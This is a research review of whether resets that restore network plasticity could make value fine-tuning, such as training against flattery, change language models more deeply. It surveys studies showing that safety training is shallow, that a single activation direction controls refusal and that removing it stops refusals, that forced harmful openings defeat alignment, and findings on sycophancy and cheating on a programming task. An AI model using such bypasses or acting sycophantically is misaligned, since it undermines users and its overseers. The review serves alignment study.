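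A much simpler method nearly matched LoRR on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Liu and colleagues took standard preference optimization, which penalizes a model for departing from its starting behavior, and made the penalty a hundred times stronger. The average score was 39.6, compared with 39.9 for LoRR. Elsewhere in the paper, LoRR's average for the same model is 37.95, and nearly all of the difference between the two LoRR averages comes from two contests with about 40 and 30 problems. Gaps of a point or two in these averages therefore mean little.

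The results do not vary consistently with model size either. Among five Qwen3 models, LoRR raised the average at 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters and lowered it slightly at 1.7 and 8 billion. The largest model improved most, from 51.5 to 69.3 on GSM8K.

LoRR comes closer to value fine-tuning than Rejuvenation does because it works inside preference optimization, which developers also use to train values. Liu and colleagues trained one model on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference-labeled answers, and tested it on exam questions, where LoRR again did better than standard training. These scores don't show whether the model became more honest or less flattering, or whether training on a few examples would have reversed the change.

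### Resetting the reference and the optimizer

A developer can also reset parts of the training process and leave the weights alone. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually maximizes

reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model's current behavior, π_ref is the behavior of a frozen reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. If the reference is always the starting model, the penalty grows as the model changes. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the penalty eventually dominates and training stalls after a few hundred steps.

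*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of ProRL, NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning method, on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. When scores fell or stopped rising, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and cleared the optimizer's running averages, but left the trained model's weights unchanged. Right after such a reset, the penalty for diverging from the reference is zero because the two models are identical.

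Training consisted of eight runs and included some resets. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores began improving again. The final model did 14.7% better on math and 13.9% better on coding than the starting model. Those gains come from the whole recipe, which also added training data, penalized answers that failed to stop, and eventually allowed longer responses.

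The team always reset the reference and the optimizer together, so the results don't show which one helped. Resetting the optimizer has a basis in plasticity research. *SingularClip* (2026) lists partial resets of the optimizer's state among the known remedies, because averages from earlier tasks can push the weights in the wrong direction on a new one. Resetting the reference only loosens a constraint the developers had imposed, so it could help even a network that had lost no plasticity.

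If the starting model flatters users, a penalty for departing from it also discourages removing the flattery. Updating the reference model during training would let small changes add up to a large one. But because the penalty compares outputs, that larger change could come from suppressing the model's old judgments more strongly without replacing them.

The penalty also guards against models that exploit flaws in the reward. NVIDIA's team could loosen it partly because programs checked the answers to its math and coding problems. No program can reliably check whether a review is frank, so value training usually relies on a learned reward model, which is easier to exploit.

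*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) trains on preferences using a reference between the current model and the starting one. On three datasets, this gave higher rewards than a fixed reference did for the same divergence. The score is again the reward, so it is unknown how deeply the training changed the model.

### Continued pretraining after a reset

Only one of these experiments reset a language model toward random weights. Han and colleagues, who proposed FIRE, pretrained a model with 0.1 billion parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then continued training on a mixture of those articles and a broader collection of web pages, starting from either the checkpoint with the best validation loss or later ones at 30,000 and 60,000 steps.

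Models trained longer on Wikipedia ended the second stage with a worse loss on held-out text. A full reset to random weights did even worse, although the gap narrowed with longer pretraining. Full resets had often been competitive in the same paper's image tests. Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the language model's existing knowledge helped more than regaining plasticity through a reset would have.

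Han and colleagues found that milder resets did help. Averaging the trained weights with the random initial ones, a form of shrink-and-perturb, worked better than no reset. FIRE, which moves weight matrices toward orthonormal ones, did better still and kept its advantage even from the 60,000-step checkpoint. In vision transformers, they apply FIRE only to the query and key matrices, the same matrices that Dong reinitialized.

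This is the most direct evidence that methods from small networks can help a pretrained language model learn new text. But the model was tiny, and its first stage of training continued well past the point of best validation loss. Large models usually see much more varied text and repeat less of it. Han and colleagues note that they have not tested FIRE on larger models or in fine-tuning.

### Random weights and base-model weights

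A reset toward random weights and a reset toward the base model do very different things to values. Write a fine-tuned model's weights as B + D, where B is the base model's weights and D is the change from fine-tuning. Let R be a set of random weights. Averaging half-and-half gives

toward the base model: B + ½D

toward random weights: ½B + ½D + ½R

The first leaves the base model's contribution whole and halves what fine-tuning added. The second halves both and adds noise.

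Suppose a weight that helps produce flattering answers is 1.0 in the base model, and value fine-tuning has reduced it to 0.4. Averaging with the base model raises it to 0.7, which undoes half of the training. Averaging with a random weight of −0.2 lowers it to 0.1. A different random weight could have raised it, and the same noise would also damage weights that store chemistry or grammar. But random weights don't encode a tendency to flatter. UNDO, Lee and colleagues' unlearning method, damages a model in this way before retraining it.

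For Rejuvenation, returning toward the base model helps because the unwanted change is in D. Thirty-two passes through the math examples made the model overconfident, a fault the base model did not have. Flattery, however, may already be in B, as the findings of *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggest. If so, averaging a frank model with its base model would tend to bring the flattery back.

This kind of averaging has no effect before fine-tuning starts, because D is still zero and the base model would only be averaged with itself. So Rejuvenation cannot restore plasticity that a model lost during pretraining, which is the loss the proposal is mainly about.

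Averaging a value-trained model's weights with those of its starting point probably acts much like turning the value training down. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), which studies how to adjust the strength of alignment, supports this concern. It mixes the token scores of an aligned model with those of the reference model it started from, and an equal mixture approximates a model trained with twice the penalty for leaving the reference. The paper also proposes mixing the two models' weights instead, which takes less compute.

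*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models show elasticity: they tend to return toward their pretraining behavior under further training, and do so faster the more alignment training they have had. Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's pushes in the same direction, since it moves the weights part of the way back to the base model before the new training begins.

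The choice of reference model can also help the developer, though. LoRR usually averages with an instruction-tuned model, so it should preserve most of the value training that model already had while weakening what the current round adds. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) addresses a safety-trained model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on a specialized subject. It finds the direction in the original model's activations that corresponds to refusal and writes that direction back into the fine-tuned weights. This needs no further training, but it restores an earlier behavior and doesn't make the network easier to train.

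### The missing measurements of values

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a plasticity-restoring reset to a pretrained language model and then measured its values. Ability scores can't replace that measurement. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that when four instruction-tuned models were trained on ordinary tasks, supervised fine-tuning changed their safety, factuality and controllability considerably more than reinforcement learning with checkable rewards did. The supervised training before Rejuvenation could have caused similar changes, and the averaging could have reversed them or added others, but math scores would not show any of this.

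Later training may also not repair everything that a reset disturbs. Rejuvenation cut the average score on the three science and general-knowledge tests from 8.3 to 2.8. Reinforcement learning on math then raised it to 15.3, but this recovery was not guaranteed, because the rewards covered only math. Similarly, if a developer averaged a well-behaved model with its base model and then rewarded frank story reviews, the model's refusals of dangerous requests might not return.

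Preference training in repeated rounds is the closest setting to the missing experiment. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares starting each round from the supervised model, from the latest model, and from a weighted average of the latest model and the previous starting point. According to the paper, continuing from the latest model is risky if it has picked up bad behavior that later rounds cannot remove.

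An experiment could test that warning. The first round of training would reward flattery, so the supervised model that preceded it could serve as a rough baseline. The second round would reward frankness, starting from the first round's model, from an average of that model and the supervised one, or from weights treated with FIRE. If all three ended up equally frank, a relearning test would show which had kept the most flattery from the first round.

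## What alignment training changes inside a model

A reset could make value fine-tuning deeper only if ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the old computation in place. The best-known evidence that it does is from 2023 and 2024 and mostly concerns one behavior, refusing harmful requests. Some studies compare a model's outputs before and after training, while others examine its weights and activations. Later work has confirmed some of these findings and shown that others apply less broadly.

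### How small a change can produce aligned outputs

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) tested the superficial alignment hypothesis by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Human raters judged its answers to 300 new prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers helped, but more examples alone did not seem to.

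So a base model needs very little data to become a decent assistant, but this is weaker evidence about values, because only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested the LIMA approach on Llama-2 base models. It made them slightly more toxic and more harmful than they were without any fine-tuning, so learning to answer in an assistant's format evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

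Critics of the hypothesis object that a model that already has the knowledge should reach its best score after very little training, and on many tasks it doesn't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured program lengths in a way that could reconcile the two sides. They found that base models could reach strong scores, but reaching their best scores took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. Post-training therefore makes existing abilities much easier to use, which is a substantial change even if it adds little knowledge. They tested math, translation and instruction following, so the result may not carry over to values.

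Chen and colleagues tested directly how much of alignment a shallow change can reproduce. They froze every layer of a Llama-2 base model except the last matrix, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. They then added a correction ΔW to that matrix:

scores = (W + ΔW) f(x)

Here f(x) is the base model's final activation on the text x, and W is the model's original last matrix. The correction ΔW was trained to reproduce the output probabilities of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's aligned version of the model. It can change which words the model chooses, but not what the earlier layers compute.

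| Test | Model size | Base model | Base with new last layer | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math, correct | 7 billion | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Grade-school math, correct | 13 billion | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7 billion | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 13 billion | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score | 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
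| Toxicity score | 13 billion | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new last layer also matched the aligned models on a test of harmful requests. Across the two model sizes, it recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in math. In one math problem about the total cost of some pastries, the corrected base model set out the steps just as the aligned model did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

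A linear correction was enough to stop the harmful answers, so the base model's final activations must already have distinguished harmful requests from others, at least on these tests. But the result doesn't show that Meta's training changed the model equally little. That training could have changed the earlier layers a great deal and still given Llama-2-Chat outputs that a new last layer can imitate, just as the bilingual model matched an English-only model's outputs but not its internals.

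### Refusals and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues explain why safety training might mainly change the start of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made base models' responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can succeed just by making the opening words more likely.

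Nothing in standard training penalizes this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a response that begins badly, so the reward cannot correct one. Qi and colleagues found that the aligned models became much more likely to produce harmful text once a response had started that way. They extended the effect of safety training to later tokens by adding examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The original training was shallow partly because its examples did not cover such cases, and fixing that did not require a reset.

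The pattern also appears in newer models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured the divergence between the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and found that it fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 by the twentieth. They attribute this to weaker gradients at later positions. To locate unfinished training, they look for tokens to which the base model still assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting.

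The number of such tokens is weak evidence by itself. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so whenever two models differ, each must favor some tokens more than the other does. That analysis also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned Llama 3 model, so separate pretraining may account for some of the difference. The intervention by Bach and colleagues is stronger evidence. When they penalized these tokens during generation, the share of responses that stayed harmful after a harmful start fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general ability tests barely changed.

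A model can still recognize harmful text deep into a response even if alignment training has only a shallow effect on its outputs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, inserts it again partway through a response, and examines the model's activations at that marker. Simple classifiers can use these activations to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and they become more accurate as the response gets longer. The same signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the response. So the model can apparently represent harmfulness deep into an answer without acting on it. In that case, value fine-tuning would need to strengthen the connection between recognition and behavior, and might not have to replace much of the older computation.

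### Wrappers, bypasses and a refusal direction

Three older studies are the usual evidence that the computation behind an unwanted behavior survives fine-tuning. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) mainly examined small models and artificial tasks whose solutions were understood. Fine-tuned models often seemed to have lost an ability, but in most cases they still had it and had learned a small transformation on top of it, which the paper calls a wrapper. A little further training on a related task revived the ability.

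In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used preference optimization to make GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, less toxic. They had first identified weight vectors that promoted toxic words. Training hardly changed these vectors, but small changes to other weights shifted the model's activations so that they triggered the toxic vectors less strongly.

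The third study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), examined 13 open chat models and found in each a direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Removing this direction stopped most refusals, and adding more of it made the model refuse even harmless requests.

If training against flattery works the same way, a model trained to give frank reviews might still compute the flattering verdict, or keep its flattery units intact but rarely activate them. The wrapper and toxicity studies are the closest evidence for this, but their models were tiny by current standards. The refusal study used larger models, but finding a single direction that controls refusal shows only that the decision passes through that direction. Training could still have added a great deal of new computation that feeds into it.

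*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. Safety training may change behavior without fully changing the underlying representations, but the review treats this as an open hypothesis about particular models and interventions. According to the review, findings about refusal directions can suggest what to test in another model but cannot establish that any model is safe overall.

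### Safety and general learning share the same directions

If safety training added a separate component, it should be possible to find changes to the weights that affect safety and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for them in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They began with the alignment update

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

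and found the k strongest directions in each of its matrices. Next they fine-tuned the aligned model further, either on 20,000 math problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of this new update that lay along the alignment directions and measured its effect. Compared with random directions, the alignment directions made the math update better at math and the harmful update more harmful. So these directions have a strong influence on behavior in general, and not specifically on safety.

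Ponkshe and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they deleted random directions, but math accuracy fell faster.

They also measured how much two updates have in common. If the columns of Q and R span the strongest directions of each, with k_Q and k_R directions respectively, the overlap is

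‖QᵀR‖²_F / min(k_Q, k_R)

The overlap score is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when they span the same space. The harmful update overlapped most with the math update. If the model had a distinct safety region, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment update, because it undoes what that update did. Activations showed a similar pattern, and two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with math problems.

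This finding and the single refusal direction can both be true. The overlap measure compares the directions that carry most of the variation. In a model with thousands of dimensions, one direction could control refusal and hardly affect that comparison. Ponkshe and colleagues have good evidence against a separate region that holds everything related to safety, but such a direction could still exist inside a broadly shared space.

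If flattery is equally entangled with general ability, a developer will have trouble finding weights to reset that contain the flattery and little else. But entanglement doesn't show that the training went deep, because an update could lie in directions that affect many of the model's abilities and still leave most of the computation that originally produced flattery intact.

The same distinction applies to Lin's (2026) argument in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Lin rejects the idea that fine-tuning is a removable safety filter on a neutral core, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that store knowledge and skills. The article is a perspective piece with no new experiments, and it is right about how developers train models. However, a change to those shared weights can be either deep or shallow, and the bypass in GPT-2 was also written into the model's ordinary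 weights. It is even possible to build a detachable filter. Chen and colleagues attached their separately trained correction to a model that had lost its safety training and recovered 88% of the alignment effects.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the internal features of models before and after fine-tuning. It reports that supervised fine-tuning alters different features in different layers depending on the task, and that safety alignment has its own pattern across the layers. Ponkshe and colleagues also checked individual layers and found none in which safety and general learning separated. The two results are compatible if safety training changes some layers more than others but, within each layer, uses directions shared with general learning.

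In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. They found that the training left strong biases in the activations, and they could identify the subject from these biases with simple tools. Such biases are roughly what one would expect if training had added something to the old computation. Value fine-tuning usually covers many subjects, though, and might leave a less obvious trace.

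### Which training stage sets expressed values

Developers try to teach models more than refusal. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change, during post-training. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They define a model's value on a topic as these three probabilities, each averaged across the answers, and call a change in them between two checkpoints a drift. The measure covers only what a model writes, so it can't detect whether anything deeper has changed.

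Supervised fine-tuning caused large shifts in models' stances early in training. Bhatia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot. The trained model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became no more neutral, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration, but each model moved toward the most common stance in its data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

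Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimization on two popular datasets then changed these positions much less. They call the drift minimal, but some of their figures are fairly large. On climate change, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than training on Alpaca had on immigration.

Preference training did little in most cases, possibly because the model had become rigid after supervised fine-tuning. Another possible reason is that the preference data gave it almost nothing to learn about values. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in tone, length or style.

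To separate the two explanations, Bhatia and colleagues made new preference data for 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. Using three algorithms, they trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on immigration.

| Algorithm | Trained to prefer support | Trained to prefer opposition |
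|---|---|---|
| PPO | No change | Almost no change |
| DPO | Support became much stronger | Moved partway toward opposition |
| SimPO | Support rose by 0.15 | Smaller and slower drift than DPO |

DPO, a common preference algorithm that needs no separate reward model, clearly shifted the model's values once the data contained a difference in values. This is evidence against the model being generally unable to change. PPO hardly shifted the values when trained on the same data, but it also penalizes departures from the starting model. When Bhatia and colleagues weakened that penalty, the values drifted further, so at least part of the apparent rigidity came from a constraint the developer had set.

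DPO's partial shift toward opposition is harder to interpret. Its loss on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is its frozen starting copy, β is a constant and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the learning signal is strongest when the starting model already finds the preferred answer likely. At the first step, however, π and π_ref are the same, both logarithms are zero, and every pair gets the same weight.

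A simpler reason may be that an unlikely position starts further from the target. Raising its probability from 5% to 50% requires a change of about 2.9 in log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 75% requires only 1.1. Even a fully plastic network might therefore get only partway to the target in a fixed amount of training.

The experiments don't measure plasticity, so they can't rule out some rigidity. Bhatia and colleagues could have trained the fine-tuned model and its base model on the same supervised answers expressing the opposite position. If the fine-tuned model took much longer than the base model to adopt that position, some rigidity would be likely, though elasticity could also play a part. The existing results, including the speed of the first drift, favor a weak training signal and the penalty as explanations.

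Larger models show a similar division between stages. In a 2026 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described applying only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, choices in alignment dilemmas, and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other model families.

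A later post from Google DeepMind reports that filtering out the supervised examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it. The team analyzed traits including expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date. If supervised fine-tuning mainly selects a persona from pretraining, the model could acquire the persona's traits even if no example shows them. The pretrained computation would then matter even for traits that first appear during fine-tuning.

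### From refusal to honesty, goals and care

The findings about first tokens may not carry over to honesty. Whether to refuse is often a yes-or-no decision, and a refusal has a standard opening. A frank review of a short story has no standard opening, and the model has to judge the plot, the dialogue and the ending. A blunt first sentence doesn't ensure that the rest of the review will be honest. In Chen and colleagues' larger model, a new last layer was also less successful at producing truthful answers than at preventing harmful ones.

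The closest evidence on honesty comes from Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, who tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. Each test began with a short moral account, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, then had a user disagree. Their main score is the increase in how often the model abandons the inserted verdict:

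S = P(change | user disagrees) − P(change | neutral remark)

They inserted both verdicts in turn, so the score measures how easily the model yields, regardless of which verdict is correct.

In most model lines, the model yielded before post-training began. In the open model OLMo-3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developers added instruction data midway through pretraining. In Apertus 8B, another open model, the score stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 lines, post-training typically changed the average score by only 0.11, in either direction.

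That average hides a much larger change in which questions make a model yield. Huang and Cai tried to use earlier checkpoints to predict a finished model's pattern of yielding across 240 moral accounts. They first accounted for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error they could remove by adding its pattern of yielding. A score of 1 means the prediction became perfect, and 0 means the pattern didn't help.

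| Source of the prediction | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|
| The model's own checkpoint after preference optimization | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| The best model trained differently from the same base | up to 0.44 |
| The base model | up to 0.15 |

These figures cover six finished models whose post-training included supervised fine-tuning. Five versions of OLMo-3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. In a similar test, their base model's pattern removed between 0.33 and 0.94 of the error. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to cause much of the reorganization, which fits the findings on expressed values.

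The general readiness to give in, then, mostly predates post-training, but post-training largely determines where a model gives in. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only puts a thin cover over unchanged behavior. But it doesn't show that training replaced the old mechanism, because small changes in how a model processes each account could redirect the same tendency to yield. Activations improved predictions of the final patterns by up to 0.26 over behavior alone, but prediction can't show which activations caused the yielding. A relearning test on these models would help, and many of their intermediate checkpoints are public.

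There is even less evidence about goals and care for others. Google DeepMind's tests of cheating and alignment dilemmas come closest to testing goals, but they measure only behavior. Bhatia and colleagues recorded opinions, and a model that supports action on climate change in its answers may still give it no weight during a long task. The internal studies of refusal and toxicity examined how models avoid certain outputs. Caring about someone also requires noticing when they need help that nobody has asked for, and finding a refusal direction doesn't show whether a model would do that.

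## Why a network that can learn may still change little

The proposal assumes that value fine-tuning stays shallow because the network has lost plasticity, and that restoring plasticity would lead fine-tuning to rewrite old computation. A model small enough to work out by hand gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

### A model with two weights

The model has weights w = (3, 1), and its output on an input x is

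w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the output measures how much the model flatters, and the input (1, 1) stands for a short story. The output is 3 + 1 = 4, and the developer wants 0. With a squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

−η(w · x − y)x

where y is the target and η is the learning rate. Every step is a multiple of (1, 1), so it lowers both weights by the same amount. Training ends at (1, −1), where the output on the story is exactly 0. The model has learned its task perfectly, so it has no lack of plasticity.

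The input (1, −1) can stand for a business plan, which the model never saw in fine-tuning. The model's output for the plan is 2 both before fine-tuning (3 − 1) and after (1 + 1). Shrinking the weights before fine-tuning changes this result.

| Step before training | Weights before training | Weights after training | Output on the story | Output on the business plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
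| Halve the weights | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Reset to zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With many training inputs, each step is a weighted sum of those inputs. Training can therefore change the weights only in directions that the inputs cover, and the part of the weights orthogonal to all of them never moves. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, write the end point as

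w_final = P⊥w_old + P∥w_target

where w_target would give the right answer on every input, P∥ keeps the part of a vector that the training inputs cover, and P⊥ keeps the rest.

This end point is also the solution nearest to the starting weights. Weights of (0, 0) would fit the story too, but they are about 3.2 units from (3, 1), while (1, −1) is about 2.8 units away. Once the error reaches zero, the gradient is also zero, so the weights stop changing.

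The error that remains on new inputs depends only on how far the old weights differ from the target weights in directions the training inputs do not cover. With 100 random training inputs in 1,000 dimensions, about 90% of the squared difference remains, however well the model learns. More varied data reduces this error directly. If the developer adds the business plan to the training set with a target of 0, the weights go to (0, 0) without any reset.

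Multiplying the old weights by λ before training gives

w_final = λP⊥w_old + P∥w_target

so the old behavior that training does not reach shrinks by the factor λ, whether or not the developer wants to keep it. Suppose the model has a third weight of 5 that answers chemistry questions. Halving all the weights cuts the flattery about business plans from 2 to 1, but it also cuts the chemistry weight to 2.5. Retraining on chemistry questions alone would bring that weight back to 5 and leave the flattery at 1. The benefit comes from damaging everything and then choosing what to repair, and the model never becomes any better at learning. Lee and colleagues' UNDO tests this idea in language models.

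### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network's output is not linear in its weights, but for a small change Δ it is approximately so:

f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · Δ

The gradient ∇f(x; θ) now takes the place of the input. Training on stories changes the model's reviews of business plans only as far as the gradients for the two overlap. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives a three-layer example in which this approximation fails during pretraining but holds during fine-tuning. The term it leaves out grows with the square of the error signal, which is large in pretraining and, by assumption, small in fine-tuning. That assumption is more plausible for a base model that can already play a frank critic than for one that has to learn frankness from scratch.

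Low-rank adapters add a stricter limit. A rank-16 adapter on a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs responds to only 16 directions of the input, and the original matrix alone processes the rest. *LoRA-One* (2025) proves that in a linear setting, with a particular starting point, part of the adapter stays within a low-dimensional subspace throughout training. A low-rank change can still be large. *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (2024) proves that training can find the right change even when it is as large as the base weights, provided those weights are orthogonal to one another.

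Adding layers weakens the rule that uncovered directions never move. Shachaf and colleagues show that fine-tuning a deep linear network rescales the uncovered part of the old function without changing its direction. Their formula applies to networks that started pretraining with weights close to zero. In a two-layer version of the example, it gives a final output of about 0.9 on the business plan instead of 2. The first layer's weights contribute to every output, so lowering the output on stories also shrinks the other outputs, but chemistry would shrink by the same factor as flattery.

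In a nonlinear network, fine-tuning can also turn toward directions it did not touch at first. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study why training on harmless data can damage a model's safety. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, the change after training time t is

−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

Even if g avoids the few directions that safety depends on, the second term can point into them. Movement in those directions then grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of the movement, or t⁴, so doubling the length of a short run would multiply the damage by 16. The proof assumes that the second term points into the sensitive directions, and checking this in a language model still takes too much compute. In the same way, training on stories could change the computation that produces flattery about business plans,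 but the change wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model favors nearby solutions by design, and reinforcement learning seems to favor them even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math, science and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved more of the model's other abilities. It trains on the model's own answers, so it mostly raises the probability of answers the model already gives sometimes, while supervised fine-tuning can use answers from any source.

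To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, and hardly at all on the training method. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Supervised training on the correct answers closest to the network's own caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The same bias toward nearby solutions would probably also preserve flattery on subjects that the training data doesn't cover, though the researchers tested abilities, not values.

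Training can go further when it changes the network's features, so that the gradients of different inputs overlap in new ways. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, conjecture that this feature learning lets a network overwrite old features. They base the idea on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later learns to generalize. Raising the effective learning rate encouraged feature learning and improved generalization in warm-started networks and reinforcement learning. Shrinking the weights of a network with normalization layers also raises the effective learning rate, which gives the proposal a plausible mechanism. But overwriting some features does not guarantee overwriting the ones behind flattery, particularly if the new task can still use them.

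### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (ACL 2025) uses data compression to explain elasticity, the return of old behavior under further training. A model that assigns a text the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means better compression. The paper treats the model as a single compressor for three datasets: the pretraining text, a much smaller alignment set, and a small set of new data. According to its main theorem, as the new data grows, the fit to each older dataset changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data changes about 1,000 times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

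The argument assumes that the model is optimal for all the data pooled together, so the order of training does not matter. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, and later fine-tuning usually includes no pretraining text to preserve the old behavior. In the two-weight model, for example, fine-tuning on the story ends at (1, −1) whether it took two examples or a billion to reach (3, 1). The proof also assumes that probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which the paper names as its main theoretical limitation.

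The signs in the proof also appear to be wrong. At the minimum of a pooled loss, a small change in the model leaves the total unchanged to first order:

|D₁| dL₁ + |D₂| dL₂ = 0

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment sets, and dL₁ and dL₂ are the changes in the average loss on each. The inverse relation to size follows from this equation, but so does the fact that one loss must fall when the other rises. The theorem has both moving in the same direction. If the new data is unrelated to either older set, as the proof assumes, the loss on the alignment data should even fall slightly. The theorem therefore does not establish that further training undoes alignment, and the case for elasticity rests on the experiments.

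The first experiment tested resistance, the idea that moving toward the pretrained model is easier than moving away from it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Going backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied. The smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The loss might have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints' answers were more predictable, and so easier to learn from any starting point.

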